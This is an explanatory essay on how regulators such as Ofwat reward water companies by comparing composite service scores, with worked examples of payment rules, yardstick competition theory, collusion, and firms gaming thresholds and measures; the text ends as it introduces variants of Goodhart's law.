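# Relative performance rewards for regulated firms on composite scores, and the risk of gaming them

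## How a relative reward on a composite score works

A relative reward is a payment or penalty that depends on how a firm's score compares with other firms' scores. The water regulator for England and Wales uses relative rewards for customer service, and the US government does something similar with hospitals and health insurers. The score is usually a composite, a single number made by weighting and adding several measures of performance, such as survey ratings, complaint counts and repair times. The same design could in principle apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, if a regulator could score the safety of the models they release.

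### Why regulators compare monopolies

Most people in England and Wales get their water from whichever company holds the licence for their area. *Price reviews*, by the industry's economic regulator, Ofwat, gives the usual case for regulating such companies, which is that a company with limited competition may neglect the service its customers want or raise prices to increase its profits. The government created Ofwat in 1989, when it privatised the water authorities, and now plans to merge it into a single water regulator, probably not before 2027, according to The Independent's *Water companies to undergo ‘MOTs’ as plans for new regulator to be unveiled*.

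Ofwat's main tool is the price control, a five-year limit on the revenue a monopoly may collect from customers. The present limits run from 2025 to 2030. A company that spends less than Ofwat expected keeps at least part of the saving until the next review, which gives it a reason to become more efficient. But it can also save money by answering fewer calls and mending pipes late. A price control alone does not prevent this, so Ofwat also ties payments and penalties to service.

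To set either the limit or the payments, a regulator has to know what a well-run company could achieve, and the company knows far more about this than the regulator does. A company with many complaints can blame old pipes or difficult terrain. The regulator cannot see how hard its managers tried and has little except other companies' records to check the excuse against. Ofwat (2022) made this argument in its opinion on the purchase of Bristol Water by Pennon, the owner of South West Water. Regulated companies can turn their information advantage into undeserved profit, and the advantage shrinks when one company's reward depends on how the others perform. Economists use the term yardstick competition for regulation that bases what one firm may earn on the results of comparable firms.

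The method needs enough comparable firms. Ofwat used comparisons to determine over 80% of the industry's costs, and before the purchase it had 16 independent private companies to compare. It argued that losing one would make it harder to separate the effect of, say, population density from that of poor management, and that foreign companies differ too much in geography and regulation to replace it. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the sector in 2025, wanted supervisors who know each company to work alongside the industry-wide comparisons, according to The Water Network's *Five key takeaways from the landmark water sector review*.

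### From several measures to one number

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a guide for people who build rankings of countries, but its steps fit firms equally well. The builder chooses the measures, puts them on a common scale, gives each a weight and adds them up. A common way to do the scaling is the min-max method, which places the worst result at 0 and the best at 100:

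scaled result = 100 × (result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

A hypothetical water company is scored on three measures. Households rate it 8.0 out of 10. It receives 45 complaints per 10,000 homes, while the best company in the industry receives 20 and the worst 70. It finishes 70% of its repairs on time. Only the complaints need the min-max method, since the other two results convert directly.

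| Measure | Result | On a scale of 0 to 100 | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household rating | 8.0 out of 10 | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Complaints per 10,000 homes | 45 | 50 | 25% | 12.5 |
| Repairs finished on time | 70% | 70 | 25% | 17.5 |
| Composite score | | | | 70 |

Each step involves a choice that affects companies' rewards. Extreme results distort the min-max scale. For example, if the worst company's complaints rose from 70 to 200, the company in the table would score 86 on complaints and 79 overall, with no change in its own service. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", and equal weights are a judgement too. Two measures that move together may count the same thing twice. The handbook gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in one index. Statistics alone cannot show whether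 that is double counting or two separate facts about firms.

Adding the results also lets a firm offset a poor result on one measure with a good result on another. If complaints against the company in the table rise from 45 to 55 per 10,000 homes, it loses five points, but if its household rating also rises from 8.0 to 9.0, it gains five and its score stays at 70. To limit this offsetting, the score's designer can instead multiply the scaled results together, each raised to the power of its weight. The same changes then lower the company's score from 68.8 to 64.2, because a very low result pulls the product down more than a high one lifts it.

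### The payment rule

A relative reward turns the composite scores of a group of firms into payments. A firm's score is *s*, the median (the score of the middle-ranked firm) is *m*, the best score is *b* and the worst is *w*. The maximum bonus *B* and the maximum penalty *P* are shares of revenue.

- If *s* is above *m*, the firm receives *B* × (*s* − *m*) / (*b* − *m*).
- If *s* is below *m*, the firm pays *P* × (*m* − *s*) / (*m* − *w*).
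- If *s* equals *m*, the firm receives and pays nothing.

The *PR19 Reconciliation Rulebook* (2020) from Ofwat, the water regulator, sets payments this way for C-MeX, which scores how households rate their water company, and D-MeX, which scores how property developers rate it. A company at the median benchmark receives no payment, and the scores of the best and worst companies determine how steeply payments rise above the median and fall below it.

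Five firms, A to E, score 50, 60, 70, 78 and 80. The maximum bonus is 6% of revenue and the maximum penalty 12%.

| Firm | Score | Calculation | Payment (% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 12 × 20/20 | −12 |
| B | 60 | 12 × 10/20 | −6 |
| C | 70 | at the median | 0 |
| D | 78 | 6 × 8/10 | +4.8 |
| E | 80 | 6 × 10/10 | +6 |

Ofwat used Firm B's case to explain the rule to water companies in *Reviewing C-MeX and D-MeX for the 2024 price review (PR24)* (2023). If the five firms have equal revenues, the penalties exceed the bonuses by 7.2% of one firm's revenue, and the difference goes back to customers through lower bills.

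The incentive to gain one more point differs a good deal between the firms. For B and D, a point is worth 0.6% of revenue. E already has the full bonus, so another point earns it nothing, although a rise to 81 would cut D's payment to about 4.4%. A pays the full penalty until it overtakes B. C's own score is the benchmark, so it could climb from 70 to 77 and still receive zero. In a larger group, the gaps between neighbours are smaller and firms cannot be sure where they will finish, so the ranges where a firm gains nothing from an extra point matter less, but they do not vanish. Some respondents to Ofwat's *Consultation on the measures of experience performance commitments at PR24* (2023) complained of weak incentives at the very top and bottom.

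The rule also ignores how far apart the firms are in absolute terms. If the five had scored 68, 69, 70, 70.8 and 71, every payment would be the same as before, but a single point would be worth 6% of revenue to B or D, ten times as much. When scores are this close, sampling error in a survey can decide who pays. SES Water, a small supplier, proposed a deadband, a zone around the median with no payments, arguing that slightly different scores may not reflect any real difference in service. Ofwat refused because companies inside the zone would have no financial reason to improve. That is true, but it does not address the sampling error. A single very bad firm reduces the penalties of other firms below the median. With the original scores, if A fell to 20, B's penalty would drop from 6% to 2.4% without any change in B's own score.

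### Gates, penalty terms and cliffs

Regulators often add conditions to the basic formula. A gate is a condition a firm must meet before it can receive a bonus, whatever its score. Suppose the regulator doubles the bonus of any firm that scores 82 or more. None of the five does, so the payments stay as they were. (Ofwat had three such gates for higher household payments, and no company passed all of them in the first two years.)

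A gate can change behaviour even when nobody has passed it. Firm E, which previously had nothing to gain from a higher score, can now double its bonus to 12% by gaining two more points. Firm A is too far from the gate to be affected. The gate also creates a cliff, a point where a tiny change in score causes a large change in payment. E receives 6% at 81.9 and 12% at 82, so that last tenth of a point adds a hundred times as much to its bonus as a tenth adds to D's on the ordinary slope. The measures within a score can contain cliffs too. Part of Ofwat's score for property developers is the percentage of jobs a company finishes within a target time, such as 28 days, and a job that takes 29 days counts the same as one that takes 90.

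A penalty term is a deduction from the score or the payment, triggered by a stated failure or a low rank. Ofwat took three points off the household score of any company that offered customers too few ways to get in touch. In the five-firm example, the effect of the same deduction depends on which firm receives it. Each row below shows the payments, as a percentage of revenue, if one firm loses three points. The gate is still 82, and no firm reaches it.

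| Firm that loses three points | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | −6 | 0 | +4.8 | +6 |
| A (50 to 47) | −12 | −5.22 | 0 | +4.8 | +6 |
| B (60 to 57) | −12 | −7.8 | 0 | +4.8 | +6 |
| C (70 to 67) | −12 | −4.94 | 0 | +5.08 | +6 |
| D (78 to 75) | −12 | −6 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| E (80 to 77) | −12 | −6 | 0 | +6 | +5.25 |

The deduction costs the offending firm 1.8% of revenue if it is B or D, 0.75% if it is E, and nothing if it is A or C. When C is the offender, the deduction also lowers the median, which leaves B and D better off. A regulator that wants to penalise every offender equally would do better to deduct a fixed sum from the payment than points from the score.

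### Relative rewards and absolute targets

The main alternative is an absolute target, a fixed score set in advance, so that a firm's payment doesn't depend on how other firms perform. If the target is 70, each firm gains or loses 0.6% of revenue for each point above or below it, and the limits stay at +6% and −12%, the five firms receive exactly what they received under the relative rule.

The two rules diverge when all the scores move together. If every firm gains five points the next year, no payment changes under the relative rule. Under the absolute target, A pays 9% and B pays 3%, while C receives 3% and D and E each receive 6%. Together, the firms go from paying a net 7.2% of one firm's revenue under this target to receiving a net 3%.

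Which result is fairer depends on why the scores rose. If people had simply become more trusting of companies in general, the absolute target would reward firms for something they didn't do. Ofwat gave this as a reason to reject absolute targets for household service, along with the difficulty of setting a good target. If all five firms had worked hard, the relative rule would give them nothing for it, and a firm can improve and still pay a penalty because its peers improved too. The customer group that scrutinises Affinity Water raised that objection. Regulators use comparisons because they can't easily tell luck from effort, so the choice depends on which mistake is more likely or more harmful.

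Critics also told Ofwat that the relative rule discourages companies from helping one another and leaves them unsure what they will be paid. Ofwat replied that companies can still share good practice, and that it sends them draft scores every quarter. Its reply about uncertainty is reasonable, but its reply about sharing is weaker, at least on the arithmetic. If D taught C enough to raise C's score from 70 to 78.5, D would become the median firm and its bonus would fall from 4.8% to zero.

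Comparison also works poorly in very small groups. With two firms, the median lies halfway between their scores, so the better one always receives the full bonus and the worse one pays the full penalty, even if a tenth of a point separates them. In Wales, which has only two water companies, Ofwat kept absolute targets for service to business customers. Since 2025 it has compared companies' household scores with a satisfaction index that covers other sectors of the economy, but it still compares their scores from property developers with the industry median, according to Ofwat's *Customer measure of experience, Developer services measure of experience*. An outside benchmark largely removes the penalty for helping a peer, but it is fair only if a water company can sensibly be compared with, for instance, a shop.

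### Three ways to raise a score

Suppose firm B's score rises from 60 to 65. Its penalty falls from 6% of revenue to 3% however it gained the points, because the formula uses only the scores. Real improvement is a rise in score that comes from better performance, as when B mends burst pipes faster and the affected households rate it more highly. Gaming is raising a score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure, as when B spends the repair budget on advertising that lifts its ratings among people who have never needed its help. Misreporting is a form of gaming that uses false or selectively recorded data, as when B leaves its angriest customers off the list from which the survey agency draws its sample.

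## Economic theory of paying firms by comparison

The economic case for relative rewards began with price regulation. If a regulator sets a monopoly's price equal to its costs, the firm has no reason to cut them, because every pound it saves comes off the price. A price control lets the firm keep some of its savings, but the regulator has to guess what an efficient firm would spend. Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) proposed using other firms' costs instead of that guess. Anglian Water's *Comparative performance and incentives for the UK water industry* (2024), a paper by one of the regulated companies, quotes the economist Stephen Littlechild making a similar suggestion for water in 1986, three years before privatisation.

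### Prices set by other firms' costs

Shleifer's model has several identical firms, each with a monopoly in its own area. A firm can spend money to lower its unit cost, and each further reduction is more expensive than the last. The regulator sees what every firm spends, but it doesn't know how cheaply a firm could lower its costs or how much customers would buy at a given price. It announces that each firm's price will equal the average unit cost of the other firms, and that each firm will receive a lump sum equal to the average amount the others spent on lowering their costs.

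Write *c* for a firm's unit cost, *F(c)* for the spending it takes to reach that cost, *p* for its price, *Q(p)* for the quantity its customers buy and *T* for the lump sum. Then

profit = (*p* − *c*) × *Q(p)* − *F(c)* + *T*

The firm chooses *c*, but *p* and *T* depend only on what the other firms do. It therefore earns most by minimizing its own total cost, *c* × *Q(p)* + *F(c)*. To do this, it invests until the last pound it spends saves one pound of production costs. Because the firms are identical, they all choose the same unit cost. Each firm's price then equals its unit cost, the lump sum covers its investment, and its profit is zero. A regulator that knew everything about the firms would have chosen the same prices and investment.

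Suppose three firms have unit costs of £10, £11 and £12, and each sells 100 units. The regulator lets the £10 firm charge £11.50, the average of the other two firms' costs. If the firm cuts its unit cost to £9, its price stays at £11.50 and it gains £100, so it will make the cut if doing so costs less than £100. If the regulator had included the firm's own cost in the average, the cut would have lowered its price by 33p. The firm would have kept only £67 of the £100 saving, so it would have turned down the cut if making it cost £80.

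Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, modelled two firms whose managers dislike the work of keeping costs down. Under Shleifer's rule each firm would choose the efficient unit cost of 4, but if the price were the average of the two firms' costs, each would choose 13.1. They also note that Shleifer's result holds for any price that depends only on the other firm's cost, never falls when that cost rises, and equals the efficient cost when the other firm is efficient.

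Shleifer extended the rule to firms that differ in observable ways. The regulator estimates how much a feature such as hilly terrain adds to costs across the industry, then sets each firm's price at the cost it predicts for a firm with that terrain. If each extra 10 metres of pumping height adds 50p to the cost per unit, a firm that pumps 20 metres higher than average gets £1 more per unit. The correction works only for features that the regulator can observe and the firm can't alter. If the regulator misses one, some firms lose money through no fault of their own and others profit without effort. Shleifer compared the scheme to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, which pays hospitals a price that depends on the patient's diagnosis.

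A firm can also cut its costs by giving worse service. *Yardstick Competition and Quality* (Tangerås, 2009) found that spending on quality can rise or fall when a regulator introduces yardstick competition. That is a reason to reward quality separately, as Ofwat's service scores do. Regulators can also use comparisons when firms compete with each other, not only when they are separate monopolies. *Regulating Oligopolistic Competition* (Yang and Zentefis, 2023) found that when a regulator can't see the costs of a few firms competing for the same customers, its best policy includes a cap on each firm's price that depends on its rivals' prices.

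### Filtering out shared luck

The firms in Shleifer's model face no uncertainty, but a water company's results depend partly on the weather. Bengt Holmstrom showed in 1979 that the best contract for a risk-averse worker uses every measure that adds information about the worker's effort. His *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981) applied this to comparisons between workers. If the same shock affects everyone, other workers' results help to show how large it was. He wrote that "Competition per se is worthless", meaning that comparison has no value beyond this information.

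Suppose a firm's effort would earn it 70 points in a normal year, and a drought takes 5 points off every firm's score. The firm scores 65, so it pays a penalty for the weather if it has an absolute target of 70. It is still two points ahead if the regulator compares it with its peers, whose average falls from 68 to 63.

The comparison also has a drawback, because it makes the firm's payment depend on its peers' own luck. The table shows the typical error that luck causes in the regulator's estimate of a firm's effort (the standard deviation, in points), for different sizes of shared luck and numbers of peers.

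| Shared luck | Each firm's own luck | Number of peers | Error with an absolute target | Error with a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The comparison helps when the variance of the shared luck (its standard deviation squared) is larger than the variance of a firm's own luck divided by the number of peers. A regulator can also subtract part of the amount by which the peers' average departs from normal. It should subtract about 94% of that amount in the top row and only 10% in the bottom row.

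When luck follows a normal distribution, the average of all the results contains all their information about the shared shock, so the best contract needs only a firm's own result and that average. The best and worst firms' scores add no further information, and a payment rule that uses them to set its slopes, as in the five-firm example, makes each firm's payment depend on two other firms' private luck. The median estimates the shared shock less precisely than the average, but a single extreme result moves it much less.

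Filtering is valuable because investors dislike risk and charge more for capital when they bear it. Anglian Water argues that exposing companies to the weather raises customers' bills without improving service, and that targets fixed as much as six years ahead can't allow for a very hot summer. The company has a financial interest, since the industry as a whole was paying net penalties under such targets, but its reasoning matches Holmstrom's. That reasoning doesn't support comparing results that depend mostly on local conditions.

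### Tournaments

A regulator could also pay firms by rank alone, ignoring the size of the gaps between them. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed such contests between workers, partly to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on promotion to president. Two contestants each choose an average level of output, μ, at a cost *C*(μ), and luck then raises or lowers what they produce. The one with the higher output receives *W*₁ and the other receives a smaller prize, *W*₂, whatever the margin.

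One more unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how often luck produces a near tie. If *g* is the probability density of the difference between the two contestants' luck, the gain from that unit is the prize gap times *g* at the contestant's present lead. Equally able contestants choose the same effort, so the lead is zero, and both stop where

*C*′(μ) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0)

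The left side is the marginal cost of effort. Suppose luck moves each of two firms' scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the luck follows a normal distribution, *g*(0) is about 0.094, so an extra point raises a firm's chance of winning by about nine percentage points. With a prize gap of £10 million, the extra point is worth about £940,000, and each firm improves until the next point would cost that much. If customers value a point at £1 million, the right prize gap is £10.6 million. If the standard deviation were half as large, a gap of £5.3 million would be enough.

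In a tournament, effort depends only on the gap between the prizes, while their level determines whether anyone wants to enter. Lazear and Rosen showed that, if contestants don't mind risk, a well-chosen tournament produces the same efficient effort as paying for each unit of output, and so does a well-chosen fixed standard with one payment above it and a lower one below. In their account, the advantage of a tournament is that rank can cost less to observe than the level of output.

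Contests between unequal firms work less well. If one firm starts six points ahead, an extra point is worth only about £350,000 to either firm, because neither expects a close finish. Lazear and Rosen suggested handicaps for contestants whose abilities are known in advance. If luck has too little effect on the result, the contest may also have no stable outcome, because a firm that is sure to lose stops trying, its rival then relaxes, and the loser has a reason to start again.

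### The theory applied to the five firms

In the five-firm example, firms A to E score 50, 60, 70, 78 and 80, and payments run from −12% to +6% of revenue. If A improves from 50 to 55, it still pays 12%, while B's penalty grows from 6% to 8% because B is now closer to the worst score. If A falls to 40, B pays only 4%. If E rises to 90, it still receives 6%, but D's bonus halves to 2.4%.

A, C and E have weak incentives because the formula uses their own scores as the worst, median and best. Shleifer's rule avoids this by leaving each firm's result out of its own yardstick. The regulator could do the same by comparing each firm with the median, best and worst of the other four, and removing the limits on payments. A's benchmark would then be 74, the midpoint of C's and D's scores, and C's would be 69.

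| Firm | Payment, original rule | Value of one more point | Payment, own score left out | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | 0 | −20.6 | 0.86 |
| B | −6 | 0.6 | −7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.55 |
| D | +4.8 | 0.6 | +5.2 | 0.4 |
| E | +6 | 0 | +6.9 | 0.46 |

All figures are percentages of revenue. Every firm now has a reason to improve, but A pays 20.6%, which could endanger its finances and its service to customers. If the regulator brings back the 12% limit, A again gains nothing from scoring one more point. Leaving out the firm's own score restores C's incentive with little downside, but for firms at the bottom of the ranking, the regulator has to choose between a strong incentive and a limit on losses.

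The original rule's net penalty, 7.2% of one firm's revenue, would disappear if every firm received 0.6% for each point above the average score of 67.6 and paid 0.6% for each point below it. With a median benchmark and separate slopes above and below it, the total depends on how the scores are spread. Even if the maximum penalty were 6%, the same as the maximum bonus, the five firms would together receive a net 1.8%. Anglian Water's argument that equal numbers of winners and losers would make the scheme more symmetric is therefore only roughly right. The total has little effect on effort, which depends on how much a firm gains from one more point, but it affects customers' bills and investors' returns.

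### Where comparison fails

A small comparison group provides little information about the luck its firms share, and it gives each firm more influence over the yardstick. An outside benchmark, such as customer satisfaction across the whole economy, solves both problems, but it filters out only the luck that the outside firms share. It would adjust for a general loss of trust in companies, but not for a drought that lowered only the water companies' scores.

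Differences between firms call for the kind of adjustment Shleifer described. Anglian Water, for example, argues that a burst main is less likely to interrupt supply in a city, where the pipes connect in more places. It proposes using statistical models to give each company a factor, such as 0.8 or 1.2, by which the regulator multiplies the industry's median result to set that company's target. But the industry has only about 17 companies, too few to estimate the effects of many differences at once. Each company also knows its own circumstances best and will argue for the adjustments that favour it, so adjusting can bring back the information advantage that comparison was meant to reduce. A regulator also shouldn't adjust for everything that makes a firm weak, because an allowance for past neglect would reward the neglect, even if it made the contest closer.

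A deadband around the median is more useful against sampling error than Ofwat's objection to it suggests. Suppose a firm's service is exactly at the median, luck moves its score by a typical 3 points, and each point is worth 0.6% of revenue. Luck alone would win or lose the firm 1.4% of revenue on average. A deadband of two points on either side of the median, with payments rising from its edges, cuts that to about 0.5%. Ofwat objected that firms lose the incentive to improve inside the deadband, but the loss is complete only for a firm that knows it will finish there. The firm in the example lands outside about half the time, so improving its service by a point is still worth about half as much as it would be without the deadband.

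Collusion is harder to deal with. Suppose each of the five firms could save 1% of revenue by letting its score slip five points. If D did this alone, its bonus would fall from 4.8% to 1.8%, and it would be 2% of revenue worse off overall. If all five did it, no payment would change, and each firm would gain 1% of revenue at its customers' expense. A and C could let their scores slip without any agreement, since A would still be last and C would still be the median firm.

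Shleifer himself called susceptibility to collusion an important limitation. In *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (2002), Tangerås modelled firms that make a secret agreement before they learn their own costs. The agreement harms the public only if the firms can commit to paying one another, presumably because a firm that loses by it would otherwise break it. He also found that the benefit of yardstick competition disappears as the firms' private information becomes almost perfectly correlated. A regulator can compare very similar firms most accurately, since one firm's false claim stands out against another's honest report. But if the firms agree on the same false claim, the regulator learns nothing from comparing them. In a 1999 version of the paper, he contrasted this result with work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who had found that the cost of collusion vanishes in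 the same case.

Potters and colleagues tested collusion in a laboratory, where pairs of students played regulated monopolies for 50 rounds. Sixteen pairs faced Shleifer's rule and thirteen faced a price equal to the average of both firms' costs. In theory, Shleifer's rule should have produced the best possible result and the shared average 91% of it. The pairs actually reached 76% under Shleifer's rule and 88% under the shared average. Under Shleifer's rule, 56% of pairs chose the most profitable collusive cost together in more than half of the rounds, compared with fewer than 20% under the shared average.

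The students made no side payments, which Tangerås's model requires for collusion to do harm. Repeated play supported collusion instead, because a student who undercut a partner could expect the partner to respond in the next round. Shleifer's rule also gave them more to gain by colluding. A firm that competed would earn 144 under his rule and 353 under the shared average, while full collusion would earn 400 under either. A regulator might therefore do better to leave firms some profit when they compete. The experiment is weak evidence about an industry with 17 companies, because larger groups are harder to coordinate, and Potters and colleagues expected the two schemes to become more alike as the number of firms grew. An outside benchmark protects better against collusion, since water companies can't lower it by agreeing among themselves.

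Firms can also gain by harming their rivals. In 1989 Lazear argued that the prize gap that motivates effort in a tournament also motivates sabotage, so a smaller gap can be better when rivals can hurt one another. In the five-firm example, D's bonus rises by 0.6% of revenue if D gains a point and by 0.53% if E loses one. Water companies in different regions have few ways to damage each other's service, but they can easily keep a good method to themselves. Suppose the £10 firm in Shleifer's example finds a method that saves it £1 per unit and would save each of the other two 40p. If they copy the method, the first firm's price falls by 40p and it keeps only £60 of its £100 saving, although the method saves £180 across the industry.

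Anglian Water considers this a slight concern, and suggests that companies should have to share what they know about their success if they want to keep earning larger rewards. That would help with methods a regulator can describe and check, but less with informal advice between different companies' engineers, which no regulator can easily demand.

The remaining problem is that every firm can get worse while payments stay the same. Anglian Water proposes a minimum standard, such as the industry's average over the previous three years, below which no firm earns a reward. This is an absolute target, so a drought could cancel every bonus, and it wouldn't affect firms already paying penalties. If the standard were a median score of 70 and all five firms slipped by five points, D would lose its 4.8% bonus and E its 6%, while payments by A, B and C wouldn't change. D and E would have to help C to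 restore their bonuses, because C's score sets the median and improving their own service wouldn't raise it.

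## Economic theory of gaming a score

A regulator that compares firms learns which one has the best score, but not whether the score reflects what customers want. The regulator can measure only some of the things firms do that customers value, and paying for those can draw effort away from the rest, even if every firm reports accurately.

### Tasks that compete for effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of this problem. They started from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills in the tests. Both can be right, because a bonus affects both how much effort people make and where they put it.

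Suppose a water company can put effort *e*₁ into fast repairs, which the regulator measures, and *e*₂ into maintaining pipes, which it can't measure. The company's cost is

½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + 0.5 × *e*₁ × *e*₂

The last term makes the tasks compete. Each unit of maintenance raises the cost of another unit of repairs by 0.5, because the same crews and managers do both. The company also has its own reasons to do both jobs, such as its reputation and its engineers' pride, and these are worth 1 per unit of effort. If the regulator pays a bonus *b* for each unit of repair effort, the company adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

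- repairs: *e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂ = 1 + *b*
- maintenance: *e*₂ + 0.5*e*₁ = 1

Without a bonus, both efforts are 0.67. A bonus of 0.5 raises repair effort to 1.33 and cuts maintenance effort to 0.33. Total effort goes up, but the effect on customers depends on how much they need maintenance. Fast repairs are of little use if the network keeps bursting, so suppose that the value to customers is the product of the two efforts.

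| Bonus on repairs | Repairs | Maintenance | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps customers. A bonus of 0.5 leaves them only as well off as with no bonus, and a bonus of 1 leaves them much worse off, even though the repair figures improve each time the bonus rises.

If each extra unit of effort instead has a fixed value to customers, *B*₁ for repairs and *B*₂ for maintenance, the best bonus in this example is *B*₁ − 0.5 × *B*₂. The best bonus is 0.5 when both values are 1, and zero when maintenance is worth twice as much as repairs. If maintenance is worth even more, the regulator should discourage fast repairs. Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that the bonus should be smaller still if the measure is noisy and the firm dislikes risk.

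This result depends on the tasks competing. If better training made both jobs easier, so that the last term in the cost were −0.5 × *e*₁ × *e*₂, a bonus of 0.5 on repairs would raise repairs from 2 to 2.67 and maintenance from 2 to 2.33. The result also depends on the company doing some maintenance without payment. If it had no other reason to maintain pipes, it would do no maintenance with or without the bonus, so the bonus could do no harm.

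Holmstrom and Milgrom used the model to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although such clauses are common in commercial construction. Most homeowners, unlike commercial buyers, can't specify and check quality. If the job is worthless without care that nobody measures, and the builder can freely shift attention between care and speed, the best contract is a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

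### Measures that respond to the wrong effort

A company can also divide its effort badly even when the regulator measures everything it does, if that effort affects the score and the regulator's goal differently. George Baker modelled this in 1992 with workers who know more than their employer about which actions matter at a given moment. They choose the actions that raise the measure, so the employer does best with weaker incentives than the usual theory recommends.

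For example, an hour spent replacing old pipes might add 3 to customers' welfare and 1 to the score, while an hour spent answering calls faster adds 1 to welfare and 3 to the score. The cost of each activity is half the square of the hours spent on it and does not depend on the other activity. The net gain, welfare minus cost, is highest when the company spends 3 hours on pipes and 1 on calls, which gives a net gain of 5. A company that receives a bonus for each point on the score always spends three times as long on calls as on pipes. The best possible bonus, 0.6 per point, leads it to spend 0.6 hours on pipes and 1.8 on calls, for a net gain of 1.8, or 36% of the ideal.

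Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, later described performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is the mismatch between how a company's efforts affect the measure and how they affect the goal, and risk is the noise in the measure. A measure can have little of one and a lot of the other. A phone system records waiting times to the second, so there is almost no noise, but a company can shorten them by hurrying callers off the line. A score's past correlation with the goal is a poor guide to distortion, because a mild winter can improve both the score and the service even if the company's own efforts affect them differently.

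Composite scores add a further problem because the company can choose how to gain points. In the first worked example, the score of the company that got 70 gave a weight of 50% to its household rating and 25% each to complaints and repairs. The table shows three ways for this company to gain a point, with invented costs.

| Way to gain one point | Change needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Household rating | 8.0 to 8.2 | £600,000 |
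| Complaints per 10,000 homes | 45 to 43 | £300,000 |
| Repairs finished on time | 70% to 74% | £900,000 |

If a point brings in £500,000, the company will work only on complaints until further cuts become too expensive. Suppose the regulator thinks repairs matter most and moves half the weight to them from the household rating. A point from repairs now costs £450,000, so the company will do some repair work, but it will still start with complaints. The cheapest way to receive fewer complaints may be to make complaining harder. Ofwat's deduction for offering too few ways to get in touch blocks one such method.

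The weights reflect what the regulator values, but the company's spending depends on both the weights and its costs, which only the company knows well. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, give the example of the law school rankings by the magazine U.S. News, which publishes its weights. Law schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their median entrance test scores and created make-work jobs for their graduates to raise their employment figures.

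### What gates and cliffs do to effort

A bonus paid only at or above a threshold score gives a firm strong incentives near the threshold and weak ones elsewhere. Suppose a company receives a bonus of 6% of revenue if it scores 82 or more and nothing otherwise, and its score varies by luck, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. An extra point of real improvement raises its expected bonus by 6% of revenue multiplied by the increase in its chance of scoring at least 82.

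| Expected score | Chance of the bonus | Value of one more point (% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 76 | 2% | 0.11 |
| 79 | 16% | 0.48 |
| 82 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 84% | 0.48 |
| 88 | 98% | 0.11 |

A company that expects to score 73 has almost no incentive to improve its score, and neither does one far above the gate. Better measurement weakens the incentive further for companies away from the gate. If luck moved the score by only 1 point, an extra point would be worth 2.4% of revenue to a company expecting to score 82, but only about 0.03% to one expecting to score 79.

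Thresholds within the score cause bunching, a pile-up of results just on the good side of each threshold. If a regulator counts the share of jobs that a company finishes within 28 days, the company gains by moving a crew from a job that is already 40 days old to one that would otherwise take 29. The records will then show many jobs at 27 and 28 days, few at 29 and 30, and a long tail of much later ones. Bunching alone doesn't prove misreporting, because a company can produce the same pattern by working hard on jobs that are nearly late.

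Firms can also shift results between periods. A company on course to score 81 two years in a row would miss a gate of 82 each time. If it can bring one point forward, perhaps by rushing work planned for January, it scores 82 and 80 and collects one bonus. A company on course for 84 and 80 can hold two points back and collect two bonuses. A company certain to miss this year's gate benefits from moving as many poor results as it can into this year. Average service is the same or worse in every case.

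The evidence for this comes mostly from sales staff, whose bonuses often depend on annual or quarterly quotas. In 1998 Paul Oyer found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their financial year, and less at the start, than in the middle, after allowing for the ordinary business cycle. This is the standard test, but Oyer used company-wide sales and could not see the contracts, so some of the year-end rise may come from extra work rather than shifted orders. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) gives more direct evidence from a large software vendor whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more. Staff agreed to much lower prices in the quarters when closing a deal paid them best, which cost the vendor 6% to 8% of revenue.

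Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modelled every sales agent at a contact lens manufacturer. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), agents with no chance of making their quota had a reason to put off work until the next cycle, and removing the quotas raised the firm's profit. A utility can also choose when to finish jobs, log complaints and start disruptive roadworks, though it can't move a year's survey answers as easily as a salesperson can move an order.

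Relative rewards make some payment thresholds harder to game, because a firm doesn't know exactly where the median will fall until the year ends. Frequent feedback makes gaming easier again. Ofwat's quarterly draft scores show each company how close it is to the threshold while there is still time to shift results.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four ways this happens, which often occur together. In the paper's terms, the goal is what the regulator wants and the proxy is what it measures.

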